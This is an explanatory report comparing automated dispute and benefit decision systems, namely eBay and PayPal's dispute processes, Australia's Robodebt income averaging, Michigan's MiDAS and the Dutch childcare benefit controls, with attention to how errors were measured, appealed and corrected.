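# Automated decisions on disputes and benefits: how errors were found and corrected, and the lessons for overseeing AI

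## What automated adjudication is, and the systems compared

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide a dispute or an entitlement, or to determine so much of the outcome that staff rarely change it. Online marketplaces adopted it in the early 2000s for disputes between buyers and sellers, and governments later applied it to unemployment insurance, income support and childcare benefits. *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010) put the caseload of eBay and its payment company PayPal at more than 60 million disputes a year. Colin Rule directed online dispute resolution for the two companies, which means settling disputes through a website, first by guided negotiation and then by a decision if that fails.

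Buyers and sellers kept using the eBay and PayPal systems for years, but benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software in ways that led to wrongful findings against tens or hundreds of thousands of people. A wrongful finding is a decision that a person owes money, committed fraud or loses a benefit when the facts or the law do not support it. Some of these decisions had no legal basis, regardless of what the person had earned or done.

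### Three degrees of automation

How much must a machine do before the label fits? Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, keeps it for systems that in effect replace a human decision and excludes those that merely aid one. That line is rather coarse for tracing errors, since the amount of checking a case receives varies a good deal on either side of it. Three degrees of automation are more useful:

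- **Software decides alone.** The result takes effect before any member of staff has looked at the case.
- **Software decides unless staff step in.** An official has a human override, meaning the power to replace the software's result with a different one, but the result stands if nobody uses it.
- **Software selects cases that staff decide.** The program picks out files that look suspicious, and an official settles each of them.

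In 2015, Australia's welfare agency went from using computers to select cases for review to using them to decide cases, when it began the debt program that became known as Robodebt. Its computers had long compared tax records with the income that recipients reported. A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, later described the old practice in a passage reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The agency used discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. Before the agency raised any debt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

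Under Robodebt, the agency could raise a debt from tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It started 1,159,662 assessments between July 2016 and August 2019, according to IT Security Guru's *615,000+ robo-debts raised since data-matching project’s inception* (2020). That is about 366,000 a year, roughly eighteen times the old number of manual reviews. The degree of automation changed over time. The online part of the scheme worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, according to a government summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C).

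It is often better to assign a degree of automation to one step of a process than to a whole system. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs, a public servant decides at the last stage whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official records a failure and the computer automatically cancels the payment, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The official decides only about the excuse, so nobody decides whether cancellation is the right response to the failure, even though the process looks like a human decision on paper.

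The Dutch childcare benefit controls are a borderline case. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection, but officials decided what to do about them. Such a system counts as automated adjudication only to the extent that officials rarely depart from what the selection suggests. It still belongs in the comparison because the selection determines who faces a harsh inspection.

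### Error, appeal and overturn rates

People discussing these systems often confuse three rates. The error rate is the share of all decisions of one kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone contests them. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that the people affected contest, and the overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes. The reviewer may be the body that made the decision (internal review) or an independent tribunal, court or dispute body (external review).

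Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. Fifty people appeal, and the reviewer changes 30 of the decisions. The error rate is 20%, the appeal rate 5% and the overturn rate 60%. If the reviewer judged all 50 appeals correctly, 170 wrong decisions are still in force.

An agency or a journalist usually wouldn't know about the 200. They would know only that 30 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 20 were correct. With no information about the other 950, they could conclude only that the error rate was between 3% and 98%.

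Narrowing that range requires rechecking decisions that nobody contested. Australia's Department of Human Services did something close to this in 2014, before Robodebt began, when it tested income averaging. This method spreads income earned over a long period evenly across shorter periods and treats each share as what the person earned in that period. Just over 95% of the debts calculated this way differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the summary PM&C released.

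Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the error rate of MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, reached 93%. This percentage is similar to the Australian one but measures something different. An error in Michigan meant a false accusation of fraud, whereas the Australian figure would count a debt that was wrong by a few dollars, even if the person did owe something.

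### Why a fault in software repeats

An official who misreads a payslip harms one claimant, and a colleague may read the next one correctly. Software applies the same instruction to every case that meets the same conditions, so a fault in the rule, data or code makes many decisions wrong in the same way. This is called a systemic error, though it need not affect every case. For example, averaging income works for someone who earns the same wage each fortnight but fails for someone with casual or intermittent work. Many social security recipients have no stable income. In approving the settlement of a class action over the scheme, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court held that this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials in charge (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy 2021).

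Until April 2022, the law behind the Targeted Compliance Framework said that the agency "must" reduce or cancel a payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which obliged officials to consider first whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The agencies changed neither their software nor their procedures, so cancellations under that provision were unlawful from then until July 2024, when the head of the department halted them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 such decisions, affecting 964 people. Some of these people might have lost the payment even after a proper decision, but the cancellations were still wrongful because no one had made the judgment the law required.

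Software was only part of the problem in that case. The officials did not consider the new discretion either, and a bad manual can mislead a thousand officials about as uniformly as bad code can produce wrong decisions. Software adds speed and volume, and it can remove the person who might have noticed that a result was absurd. Uniformity also makes errors easier to correct, at least in principle. Once an agency accepts that a rule is faulty, one correction fixes all later cases, and the agency's records can help identify the people already harmed.

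### The five systems

| System and operator | Years | What it decided | Number of cases | Degree of automation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute systems of eBay and PayPal | Early 2000s onward | Disputes between buyers and sellers | More than 60 million a year in 2010 | Software alone in 90% of disputes, staff in the rest | Still in use |
| Robodebt, Australian Department of Human Services (later Services Australia) | 2015–2019 | Whether recipients had to repay past benefits | 794,000 debts against 526,000 people | Software alone at first, with more staff later | Government stopped averaging-only debts in 2019 and cancelled averaged debts from 2020 |
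| MiDAS, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | 2013–2015 (period of the false findings) | Whether claimants had committed fraud | About 40,000 people wrongly accused | Software alone in many cases, staff involved in others | Agency changed it in 2015; US$20 million settlement in 2024 |
| Childcare benefit controls, Dutch tax authority | Mid-2000s to 2019; risk model from 2013 | Whether parents kept or had to repay the benefit | Tens of thousands of families | Software selected cases, staff decided | Government resigned in 2021 and compensated parents |
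| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australian employment department and Services Australia | 2018 onward | Whether job seekers' payments stopped | 985 unlawful cancellations under one provision, more under others | Staff recorded a failure, software then cancelled the payment | Partly on hold since July 2024; two elements resumed in October 2026 |

The 90% in the first row seems to include disputes that buyer and seller settled between themselves through the website, as well as those a program decided. Rule described these disputes as "resolved entirely by software" and added that most cases ended amicably, but did not separate the two groups.

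The Robodebt figures of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people come from the royal commission's report, which Carney cites, and the public broadcaster SBS gives the same numbers. Other published counts differ, partly because some count debts and others count people or assessments. The average person in the scheme had about one and a half debts, and one assessment could produce several debts if the person had received different types of payment. The assessments that IT Security Guru reported led to 617,018 debts, a total that leaves out the scheme's first year.

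Other differences depend on which debts a writer includes. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that the same programs also raised debts from payslips and bank statements. In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel only the debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It counted 470,000 of these, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program*. Zhang (2020) reported in *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* that they affected 373,000 people.

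A year later Murphy put the number of people with averaged debts at about 433,000, of whom 381,000 had repaid money. The class action had about 648,000 members, more than the royal commission's total, because it included some 202,000 people whose debts did not come from averaging. Of the rest, about 394,000 could recover compensation, and the state had collected nothing from the other 52,000 or so.

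One discrepancy is hard to explain this way. Murphy gives a total of at least A$1.763 billion demanded from 433,000 people, while SBS gives nearly the same sum, A$1.76 billion, for 526,000 people, a difference of 93,000. The royal commission reported two years after Murphy and had a wider brief, so its count is probably safer to use.

The count of 964 people in the Targeted Compliance Framework is also narrow. In March 2025 the employment department paused further penalties because of failures affecting more than 10,000 people, according to a welfare council's statement on Medianet (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman also cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman cites this figure when discussing a separate provision, which covers job seekers who do not contact their employment service again in time.

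That provision is one of the two elements that resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR, the employment department, expects to restart the rest in early 2027. Its head wrote in August 2026 that cancellations for persistent failures will stay on hold until the department has put safeguards in place, including human involvement in key parts of the decision (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

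### Limits of the comparison

A marketplace dispute usually concerns a small sum and a single sale, and both buyer and seller know something about what happened. eBay sells nothing itself, so it can act as a third party between them, although it has a commercial interest in keeping both. In a benefit case, the agency that alleges the overpayment also decides whether there was one and collects the money. Murphy described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the Australian state and the people it pursued.

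Benefits decisions also have higher stakes than eBay disputes. A disappointed buyer can shop elsewhere, but a job seeker whose payment stops under the Targeted Compliance Framework loses four weeks of income and has to apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the payment is already below the poverty line. Of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. eBay's record is therefore weak evidence that its methods would be safe for deciding benefits, though some features of its design may still be useful there.

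The evidence is also uneven. eBay's figures come from the company, and the share of disputes that software resolved without staff measures workload and is weak evidence of how many outcomes were correct. Courts and public inquiries have examined the Australian benefit systems in far more detail. All four benefit systems are in the table because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often automated benefit systems fail in general.

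Most of these systems ran fixed rules that people had written, rather than using machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past cases. The exception is the Dutch risk model, which learned from earlier applications. Robodebt needed little more than division and subtraction, and the Targeted Compliance Framework adds up demerit points and applies set penalties. Journalists sometimes call rule-based systems AI, as a Bloomberg Law headline about MiDAS did.

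A fixed rule is easier to check than a learned model, because a lawyer can read it and compare it with the statute. A lawyer in Australia's Department of Social Services did so in 2014 and advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, according to the summary that PM&C released. The scheme went ahead the next year. A learned model may have no readable rule to compare with the statute, which makes this kind of early check harder. The handling of notices, appeals and repayments depends much less on the type of software that produced the decision.

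## How eBay and PayPal settle disputes by software

eBay at first relied on people. Its first customer support employee spent much of the working day stepping into quarrels between buyers and sellers, and an outside company, SquareTrade, later mediated disputes over the reviews that trading partners left about each other. In 2003 eBay took the work in-house and put Colin Rule in charge of it. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, recalled that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up. At 60 million disputes a year, each of them would have had to settle one about every two minutes of working time.

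eBay had bought PayPal the year before. The companies separated in 2015, and each now has its own procedure. Rule designed eBay's process between 2003 and 2011, and much of its structure survives in 2026, though many details have changed.

### From missing parcel to refund

Suppose a buyer pays $75 for shoes that never arrive. The average missing-item dispute was worth roughly that much, according to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014).

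In Rule's design, eBay could step in before the buyer complained. If the buyer began to worry after three or four days, eBay could tell them that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average. Today a buyer must wait until the estimated delivery date has passed and then has 30 days to report the problem, according to eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived*.

The buyer then chose a problem from a list. Most complaints about goods were that the item had not arrived or did not match the description, so the software could ask set follow-up questions, such as how the seller had shipped the item. It composed the buyer's first message from the answers. Buyers got no open text box because Rule's team had noticed that an angry first message usually spoiled the rest of the exchange. Sellers could write freely because they already had the money and wanted to avoid a bad review,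 which made them more likely to be polite. eBay has since relaxed this rule, and a buyer now ticks "I want a refund" or "I want the item" and may add a message.

Once the request is open, eBay may freeze the disputed amount in the seller's account. According to eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive*, the seller has three business days to answer and can upload tracking details, refund the buyer or write to the buyer, for example to offer a replacement. If the buyer and seller can't agree, either may ask eBay to decide. Rule described the process as a staircase from diagnosis to negotiation to a decision, and either party could move the case up a step without the other's consent.

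eBay's Australian site sets out exactly what a seller must show to win:

- The parcel went with a carrier whose tracking is integrated with eBay, and the carrier scanned it before the latest estimated delivery date.
- The tracking gives a date and a status of "delivered" or "attempted delivery".
- The delivery address matches the buyer's at least by suburb or postcode.
- For orders of A$750 or more, someone signed for the parcel.

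A program can check all of this, but the checks do not establish that the buyer has the shoes. A parcel left at the wrong house in the right postcode passes, and so does one that the courier tried to deliver and took away again. A seller who posted the shoes without tracking loses even if the buyer received them. eBay has replaced the fact in dispute with one that a computer can look up. The two presumably agree in most cases, but when they differ, eBay will wrongly decide for the seller in some cases and for the buyer in others.

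PayPal uses a different test. Under its US terms, updated in January, a buyer gets no refund for a missing item if the seller provides proof of shipment or delivery (PayPal, 2026). If the carrier accepted the shoes and then lost them, eBay would refund the buyer but PayPal, on a literal reading of its terms, would not.

In 2014 a team in eBay's customer support department decided the cases that buyers and sellers could not settle. eBay now also closes some cases automatically. If, after the buyer complains, tracking shows that the carrier delivered the parcel to the buyer's postcode, eBay closes the request within 24 hours unless the buyer asks it to step in. eBay also responds to the buyer in the seller's place if the seller bought the postage label through eBay, sent the parcel on time and charged no more than A$750. The seller then owes nothing even if the parcel is lost, so nobody has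 to establish fault.

The deadlines are short. PayPal gives buyers more time than eBay does to report a missing item and sellers more time to answer, but it gives sellers less time to appeal. Some details vary between national sites.

| Stage | eBay | PayPal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports a missing item | Within 30 days of the estimated delivery date | Within 180 days of payment |
| Seller answers | Within 3 business days | Within 10 days |
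| Case lapses | After 21 business days without activity | 20 days after opening, unless someone escalates it |
| Company decides | Usually within 48 hours | Usually within 10 days |
| Seller appeals | Within 30 days of closure | Within 10 days of closure |

Both companies' systems impose a default decision when a party does not respond in time. A PayPal seller who does not respond for 10 days loses if the buyer escalates the dispute, according to PayPal's *I am a Seller*. A buyer who does not escalate within 20 days also loses, because PayPal closes the case.

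An appeal goes back to the company that made the decision. In *Appeal the outcome of a case as a seller*, eBay asks for new information, such as tracking details or proof of an earlier refund, and its second decision is final. PayPal generally turns down appeals from people who are merely unhappy with the result or want to know why they lost. These rules help a seller who finds a delivery receipt late more than one who sent it in on time and had it misread, although PayPal's US terms also allow an appeal over an error in the decision-making.

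### Why software can handle so many of these cases

The only remedy is a refund. Del Duca and colleagues imagine a phone whose battery catches fire, damaging the buyer's home and burning the family. The buyer can recover the price of the phone through eBay, but has to sue for the burns and the damage. The software therefore avoids the hardest part of many legal disputes, because eBay never needs to put a value on an injury or work out how much of the damage the battery caused.

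More expensive goods need longer rules. In 2014 eBay's separate scheme for vehicles covered sales between $100 and $50,000, and its rules covered details such as whether the odometer was wrong by more than 5,000 miles and whether hidden engine damage would cost more than $1,000 to repair. Complaints about quality are harder to automate even when the item is cheap, because a carrier's database doesn't show whether a handbag is counterfeit. PayPal may therefore ask for receipts, third-party evaluations or police reports, and may tell the buyer to send the item back.

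Control over the payment probably matters more than the software. Today a seller who ignores a buyer's complaint can expect to lose the money. *Creating Trust and Satisfaction Online* (Edwards and Theunissen, 2007) describes eBay's British site at a time when many buyers did not pay through PayPal. The process already had set problem types and standard replies, but if a seller ignored eBay's emails for ten days, eBay closed the dispute, and the buyer could turn to SquareTrade, the police or a consumer advice service. A separate protection scheme paid out up to £105, with many exceptions.

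A hold ties up the seller's money before anyone has looked at the evidence, even if the seller has done nothing wrong. PayPal can also give the buyer a temporary refund during its review. If the buyer then loses, PayPal takes the money back after at least five business days' notice.

The sums are also too small for eBay to charge for the service. As Rule pointed out, few people will pay $30 to settle a $50 dispute, and even fewer will pay $50. eBay therefore paid for the system itself, and its internal analysis found that reduced customer service calls and increased trade on the site more than covered the cost. This gave eBay a good commercial reason to close disputes quickly, but less reason to investigate them thoroughly, because an hour of a staff member's time could cost more than the goods.

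Rule's team also used the complaints to find faults elsewhere on the site. Many buyers and sellers were arguing over who should pay return postage. The team added detailed return terms to the form sellers used to list items, and showed those terms more prominently to buyers. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. Appeals would not have had this effect, because each appeal concerns one decision and the unclear form was causing thousands of disputes.

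### What the 60 million and the 90% include

eBay's total of more than 60 million disputes a year includes a large number that have little in common with the missing shoes. These are "unpaid item" cases, in which someone wins an auction and then doesn't pay. The seller still has the goods and has lost only eBay's commission, usually less than 2% of the price. Del Duca and colleagues put these cases at tens of millions a year and describe the process as fully automated.

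The seller enters the item number, and the buyer has seven days to reply that they have paid, will pay now or do not want to pay. The seller can end the discussion at any point and give the buyer a strike. eBay suspends buyers who collect too many strikes in too short a time.

This changes the meaning of the claim that software alone resolved 90% of disputes. If the figure is right, staff took part in about 6 million of the 60 million cases, and hardly any of those can have been about unpaid items. If unpaid items made up half the total, for example, staff took part in about 6 million of the other 30 million disputes, or one in five. Software alone therefore resolved less than 90% of the disputes over real losses, perhaps much less.

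The overturn rate for unpaid-item strikes also revealed little about how many strikes were wrong. eBay automatically granted every buyer's first appeal without examining the strike, because it had decided that forgiving a first strike was cheaper than investigating it. It didn't tell buyers about this policy. About 98% of appeals were first appeals, so at least that share succeeded. Staff reviewed only later appeals, which numbered a few thousand a year according to Rule and tens of thousands according to Del Duca and colleagues.

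This way of correcting errors is crude but quite effective for the individual. A buyer who received one strike by mistake could remove it by filling in a form. eBay could allow this because wrongly forgiving a strike did it almost no harm. It also gave up the chance to learn from those appeals how often sellers issued strikes unfairly.

### How buying changed after a dispute

Rule had trouble persuading eBay's executives to spend money on dispute resolution. Satisfaction surveys didn't help him, because buyers said they were satisfied only if they had won, and the company could raise the scores temporarily by paying out more claims. In 2012 he published different evidence, a study of what buyers did after their disputes (Rule, in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*).

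The study used many hundreds of thousands of buyer accounts that had been active in one particular month. Analysts separated the buyers who had filed a dispute in that month from those who had not, and calculated an activity ratio for each account:

activity ratio = payments in the three months after ÷ payments in the three months before

A buyer who spent $200 before and $220 afterwards would have a ratio of 110%. Rule and his colleagues expected winners to spend more and losers to spend less.

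| Buyers | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | About 108% |
| Filed a dispute, all outcomes together | About 114% |
| Reached agreement with the seller | About 117% |
| Won a full refund by decision | 114% |
| Lost | Above 108%, but lower than winners |
| Case took more than six weeks | Below 108% |

Buyers who lost their disputes spent more than before, and their spending grew faster than that of buyers who had never complained. Only buyers whose cases were slow, fewer than 1% of the accounts, did worse than buyers without a dispute. Some executives refused to believe the results and sarcastically suggested giving every new buyer a dispute in the first year.

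Rule thinks the increase came from buyers feeling safer about buying again once they had been through the process and knew that help existed. He called the study a backward-looking A/B test, but an A/B test assigns people to groups at random, and these buyers chose whether to complain. People who complain may already be more attached to the site. The increase was much larger after a buyer's first dispute than after later ones, which fits Rule's explanation, but first-time complainants may also have had newer accounts that were growing anyway.

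One result favours his explanation. The increase did not appear among buyers who had asked their card issuer for a refund instead of using the website's process. These buyers had also complained about a bad purchase, so a habit of complaining cannot fully explain the difference. They may, however, have been angrier to begin with.

The result for slow cases is harder to interpret, partly because difficult cases take longer. Rule also labelled the slow cases "claim in progress", so some of these buyers may still have been waiting for their money while he measured their spending. He later told an interviewer that eBay users would rather lose quickly than win slowly, and that they considered 12 days slow (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*). The study offers some support for a preference for speed, but its cut-off was six weeks, and it did not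 compare buyers who lost quickly with those who won slowly.

Even if Rule is right about the cause, we can't tell from the study how many decisions were correct. It counts a buyer who deserved to lose the same as one who lost because of a misread tracking number. Since buyers who lost kept buying as a group, eBay could have made many mistakes without noticing any fall in trade.

### Evidence from outside the companies

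Edwards and Theunissen surveyed a little over 400 eBay users in the UK and Ireland between October 2005 and January 2006. They recruited respondents largely through eBay chat rooms and user groups, so the sample probably over-represented experienced users and people with a grievance. Two thirds had experienced a problem with a transaction, yet about 94% were satisfied with most of their eBay purchases. Only 48% of those who answered a question about dispute handling were satisfied with it.

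The respondents were at least as happy with online shopping in general, although most of it offered nothing like eBay's dispute process. Edwards and Theunissen therefore doubted that the process explained eBay's popularity and thought its size, range of goods and prices might matter more. Their challenge to Rule's account is reasonable, but it rests on a small sample of volunteers, who were judging a process with much less control over payments than the later one.

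In the survey, almost 40% of buyers who had been in a dispute said they got money back, while 36% of buyers and 33% of sellers reported no satisfactory outcome. Some of those dissatisfied were presumably in the wrong, so the answers do not measure how accurately disputes were decided. To measure that, an independent reviewer would have to find out what happened to the parcels in a random sample of closed cases.

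eBay's own records can reveal one type of error without an appeal. A parcel sometimes turns up after the seller has refunded the buyer, who then has both the goods and the money. eBay announced to British sellers that until November 2025 the seller simply lost the refund in such cases. Now, if tracking shows delivery within 30 days, eBay repays the seller and removes bad reviews linked to the claim. The same tracking record that decides a case can thus reopen it later. But the correction applies only to parcels with postage labels bought through eBay, and it cannot find a parcel that went to the wrong house.

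In Britain, consumers and smaller businesses who are still unhappy after complaining to PayPal can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and independent. In a 2026 case, the ombudsman Chris Russ found that PayPal had applied its terms fairly when it refused a buyer a refund (Russ, in *DRN 6052873*). Russ added that the buyer might still have legal rights against the seller. A company can therefore apply its own rules correctly and leave a buyer without money that a court would award.

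### The complaint that eBay favours buyers

Rule arrived at eBay expecting it to be a credible mediator, but he soon found that users rarely saw it as impartial. eBay sets the fees, decides which listings to promote and can suspend accounts. At a company conference in 2004, hundreds of sellers complained about the unpaid-item process, which they thought was designed to make them miss the deadlines for getting their commission back.

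Later complaints have more often been about buyers. For example, a 2015 report listed in EcommerceBytes' *Dispute resolution* archive covered sellers who thought eBay sided with buyers when parcels arrived damaged. The rules give sellers some grounds for this view. In a missing-item case, the seller must provide the evidence and loses by not responding. If eBay orders a refund, the case also counts against the seller's performance record.

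Rule's defence is that sellers have more experience and resources, so a fair process has to make up for the buyer's disadvantage. Somebody also has to bear the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence. A seller can buy tracked postage, while a buyer can hardly prove that a parcel did not arrive. This seems a good reason for the rule on missing items. It is a weaker reason in cases of damage, since the seller cannot see what happened to the parcel after handing it over.

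The share of cases each side wins would not show whether eBay favors buyers. If buyers won 80% of cases, eBay might be biased, or most buyers who complain might be right. Rule's study does weaken one suspected motive for bias, which is that eBay keeps buyers loyal by refunding them at sellers' expense. If buyers who lose go on to spend more, eBay has less need to do this.

eBay's interest in selling postage is easier to see. Until 30 April 2026, eBay could take over a missing-item case in Australia for a seller who had used any of several approved carriers. Since then it has done so only for labels bought on eBay. According to eBay's *Seller protections* (2026), from November sellers who use its prepaid labels also avoid paying for items damaged on the way.

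American sellers have similar worries. An August 2026 update there offered more protection to users of eBay labels, while the company was describing shipping as a growing source of revenue (Morton, *eBay Expands INR Protection For eBay Labels Amid Managed Shipping Push*). A company representative had earlier said that eBay can see all the information only when the seller uses its label. The trade blog Value Added Resource reported this in *Sellers Question eBay's New INR, Same Zip Code Return Tracking Fraud Protection*, and objected that tracking numbers from other labels show buyer and seller the same delivery data. eBay may have more data than appears on the screen. Still, two sellers with the same proof that they posted a parcel on time can now be treated differently depending on where they bought the label.

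### Chargebacks, courts and rival marketplaces

A buyer who distrusts the platform can often ask for a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment. PayPal acknowledges in its US terms that a buyer's rights against the card issuer may be broader than those under its own scheme. Buyers cannot pursue both at once, but those who lose at PayPal may still try the card issuer. If they go to the card issuer first, they cannot use PayPal's scheme afterwards.

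A chargeback gives buyers a second decision from a company that did not make the first. Sellers have no equivalent right, and a buyer's chargeback can undo a case the seller has already won. According to eBay's *Payment Dispute Seller Protections*, if eBay has decided against the buyer and the card issuer later orders a refund, eBay does not recover the money from a seller who qualifies for protection.

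Card issuers can make mistakes too. In a 2025 decision (Russ, in *DRN 5897525*), the ombudsman found it unfortunate that a PayPal customer had lost a chargeback even though her item seemed to have been delivered, but did not hold PayPal responsible because it had not decided the chargeback.

Both sides can still go to court, but the sums are usually too small to justify the trouble. Very few respondents to the survey by Edwards and Theunissen had turned to courts, lawyers or card companies after a problem. The threat of legal action probably matters more in a dispute over a $30,000 car than in one over $75 shoes.

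Competition protects buyers better than sellers. A buyer can find the same shoes elsewhere in minutes, but a seller who leaves eBay loses access to its buyers and a reputation built from years of reviews. Some American sellers have said they will leave if eBay forces them to buy its labels, and Morton reports that the company has moved cautiously on this in the United States. Sellers may therefore have some influence over the rules when they act together, but this does little to help a seller who has just lost a case.

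### Letting someone else decide

eBay has also tried giving the decision to outsiders. In 2005 car dealers complained that some buyers were threatening them with bad reviews to get extras that had not been part of the sale. A dealer who sold ten cars a month could lose more than a thousand dollars in trade from one prominent bad review, so many gave in. Rule's team set up a review by independent evaluators from three organisations.

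eBay's process for challenging reviews was modelled on the procedure for internet domain name disputes, in which the complainant chose which organisation would hear the case. Most of those cases had gone to the organisation that seemed friendliest to complainants, so eBay assigned its cases to three organisations in turn. Evaluators could discount a review if the buyer had made no real effort to complete the deal, had posted the review too late, had clearly got the facts wrong or had attempted extortion. A discounted review stayed visible with a note attached, so a dealer who repeatedly challenged bad reviews could not hide the pattern.

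The person filing the case, usually the dealer, paid $130. The fee covered the cost of the evaluators and discouraged weak complaints, but it would make no sense for a dispute like the one over the missing shoes. eBay also helped write the criteria, so it kept some influence.

Juries of users are a cheaper way to take individual decisions away from the company. eBay ran a "Community Court" in India, where panels of users voted on whether a review was unfair, and Rule included it in his 2010 presentation of eBay's system. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, later used juries for disputes between buyers and sellers as well. Volunteers can judge whether a description was misleading, which is hard to decide with a rule based on tracking data. But they may sympathise with people like themselves, and the marketplace still chooses who can vote and what evidence they see.

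The European Union tried a public alternative. From January 2016 it required online sellers to link to a dispute platform, a measure that Rule welcomed. The platform passed a consumer's complaint to the trader, and the two could then agree on an approved dispute body to handle it. But the platform could not force a trader to reply and had no control over the payment, so a trader who ignored a complaint kept the money unless the buyer found another way to get it back. On eBay, a seller who ignores a complaint about missing shoes can lose the $75 within days. The EU closed its platform in July 2025.

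## How mismatched records were turned into debts and fraud findings

When eBay decides a missing-item case, it checks that parcel's tracking record. The benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan often had no record of pay for the week or fortnight in question, so their software estimated it from pay over a longer period. The Dutch tax authority instead used a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, and its officials took back a whole year's benefit over small paperwork errors.

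### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australian law sets income support separately for each fortnight, according to what the person earned in it, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office's records came from employers, who had to report each worker's total pay for the financial year but did not have to say when in the year they paid it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the calculation, which had five steps:

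1. Take the recipient's income for the financial year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the averaged amount with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, invite the recipient to show that the report had been right.
5. If the recipient failed to do so, demand repayment of the benefit that the extra income would have ruled out.

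Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year. The job ends, and the person spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing and truthfully reporting nothing. The tax record shows A$26,000, which comes to A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. Under a simplified income test, the first A$100 a fortnight is free and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

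reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

false debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

This person owes nothing, but if the agency added the scheme's 10% penalty, it would bill them A$6,435. The real income tests were more complicated, and some let people keep more of their benefit when they took occasional work, but the mistake arose in the same way.

The software often averaged pay over the period of employment the employer had stated, according to the royal commission's overview, which is reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the employer in the example had reported the job's actual dates, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the others, and there would have been no debt. Two people with identical earnings could therefore get opposite results because one employer had reported the dates more accurately.

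Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government, had almost the same history as the person in the example. She worked full time for the first six months of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment. The agency averaged her wages over all twelve months. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, quotes her account on the website Austaxpolicy.

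Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone on benefit all year whose only earnings are A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Averaging turns this into A$100 a fortnight, which is within the free amount, so the calculated reduction is zero. The people most at risk were those who had worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, because averaging moved their wages into fortnights when they had earned nothing.

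The agency averaged the income of people who did not answer its letter, people whose explanation it did not accept, and people who went online and confirmed the tax figure. Many in the last group confirmed the figure because it was their correct total for the year, and the website did not warn them that the agency would then spread that total over fortnights when they had not worked. By 27 January 2017 the agency had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online version of the scheme.

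The online system also had programming faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it handled some allowances wrongly. It could also treat two versions of an employer's name as two employers and count the same wages twice. Programmers could have fixed all these faults without fixing the main problem, because the software produces the false A$5,850 debt when it works as its designers intended.

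### How few recipients had steady incomes

Averaging would have done little harm if most recipients had earned about the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford checked this using departmental records of people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Recipients of those payments made up around 91% of the people the agency reviewed under the scheme between 2016 and 2019.

Among recipients with earnings, very few had a stable income throughout a financial year:

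| Payment | Share with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3% |
| Newstart (unemployment) and Austudy (older students) | Around 5% |
| Parenting payments | 5–10% |

More than 90% of the people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by more than A$200. Under the simplified test, overstating a fortnight's income by A$200 can create a false debt of A$100 for that fortnight alone.

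Many people also claimed for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. Roughly 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. For people moving on or off the payment, an annual pay figure could easily include wages from months when they were not claiming.

These percentages describe recipients in general and are not the scheme's error rate. Averaging could still give the right answer for someone whose earnings varied slightly or never rose above the free amount. But the percentages show that few of the people it was used on had the steady income it depends on. As Carney points out, the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady income.

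### The defence that staff had always averaged

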